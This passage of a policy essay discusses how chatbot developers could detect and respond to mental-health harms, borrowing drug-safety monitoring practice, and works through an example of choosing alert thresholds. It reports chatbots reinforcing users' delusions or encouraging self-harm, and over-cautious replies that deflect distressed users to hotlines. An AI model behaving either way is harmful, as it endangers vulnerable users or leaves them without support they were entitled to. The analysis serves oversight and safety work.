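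A chatbot developer could follow the same order. To validate 12 reports of reinforced delusions, it would remove duplicates and match each report to a conversation and a model version. It would give the signal a high priority if the version had many users or the reports included a hospital admission. It would then assess the signal by counting similar conversations in its logs and testing the version on simulated users with psychosis. The possible actions also have close equivalents:

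| Action on a drug | Equivalent for a chatbot | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warn patients and doctors | Warn users, or change replies on one subject | Some users get less help with that subject |
| Restrict who may take it | Set age limits, cap session length or switch off memory | Some people who would benefit lose access |
| Suspend sales | Roll back to the previous version | Everyone loses the update's improvements |
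| Withdraw it permanently | Retire the model | Users who rely on it lose it |

Adam's Law already imposes restrictions by default. From July 2027, children's accounts will have memory switched off and use limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent will be able to change these settings.

A developer can act much faster than a drug regulator, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o showed. Such changes are also quick to reverse, so a developer can make one before finishing its assessment. But a rollback helps only if the earlier version is safer, and retiring a model can distress users. Vecchione and colleagues note that updates can destabilise people who have come to rely on a chatbot, so unless the danger is immediate, a developer should warn users and help them with the change.

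For most chatbot harms, the developer also decides whether to act. Article 73 gives authorities seven days to take appropriate measures after a report about a high-risk system. The code for general-purpose models sets no such deadline and calls for the company to recommend what the authorities should do.

### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold for action catches a bad version sooner but causes more false alarms. False alarms can also do serious harm if they make a useful chatbot too cautious. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for mental-health care in the United States. A chatbot that answers every mention of sadness with a hotline number may leave people who are waiting for therapy, or cannot afford it, without support.

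Suppose a developer normally confirms 10 severe cases a week, and a bad version would raise the average to 20. Whenever the weekly count reaches a threshold, the developer makes all replies about distress more cautious for four weeks. This deprives 100,000 people a week of useful support, and 1 in 20,000 of them is seriously harmed as a result. Each false alarm then causes 20 serious harms (100,000 × 4 / 20,000).

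If the counts vary only by chance, following a Poisson distribution, the table shows the expected results for a year with one bad version.

| Weekly cases that trigger action | Average weeks to catch the bad version | Extra harms before action | False alarms in 52 normal weeks | Harms from false alarms | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 4.3 | 86.8 | 98.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 18.9 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 22.5 |
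| 25 | 6.4 | 63.8 | 0.002 | under 0.1 | 63.8 |

The middle threshold is the best of the three here, and stays the best as long as a false alarm causes between about 2 and 250 serious harms, so the developer does not need a precise estimate of the help lost. If a false alarm causes fewer than 2, the threshold of 15 is better.

This is a reason to use different thresholds for different actions. At 15 cases, staff could read the conversations, which takes their time but doesn't make the replies less helpful to users. At 20, they could make the replies more cautious. They could also limit this change to the kind of conversation in which the harm occurred, so that each false alarm would do less damage.

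A smaller increase can do more harm in total because it takes longer to notice. If the bad version raised the average from 10 to 13 a week, a threshold of 20 would take about 23 weeks to catch it, and about 70 extra people would be harmed in that time. A sequential test that adds up evidence across weeks would do better than a rule that looks at each week separately.

### Where companies, clinicians and campaigners would set it

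Child-safety campaigners have argued for acting before anyone is harmed. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a 2025 California bill that would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other behaviours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Nearly any chatbot might behave badly in some conversation, so a strict reading of "foreseeably capable" could deny teenagers useful chatbots as well as dangerous ones.

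Companies have mostly objected to the cost and detail of the rules. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the July version of SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, calling its requirements overly prescriptive and burdensome. The American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. The exemption saves smaller companies money, but revenue is a poor guide to risk because a small companion app may attract many vulnerable users.

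Legislators also raised the threshold for alerting parents. The July version would have required a company to notify the parent of a child with a linked account within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm, including severe emotional harm. Under the final law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either alert the parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must also notify a parent, if practicable, when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. The higher threshold will reduce false alarms and give fewer teenagers reason to hide their troubles from the chatbot, but a child who is slowly becoming dependent or deluded may never meet it.

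Clinicians disagree about how large the problem is, and not all who want regulation want a low threshold for intervention. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend oversight proportionate to each system's risks. One mental-health chatbot in their review, Clare R, deliberately flags too many potentially harmful messages and sends them to people to check. A low threshold is reasonable there because a person can dismiss a false alarm. Most of the chatbots they reviewed had little human oversight, so messages that crossed the same threshold would have to trigger an automatic response, and no one would notice when it was wrong.
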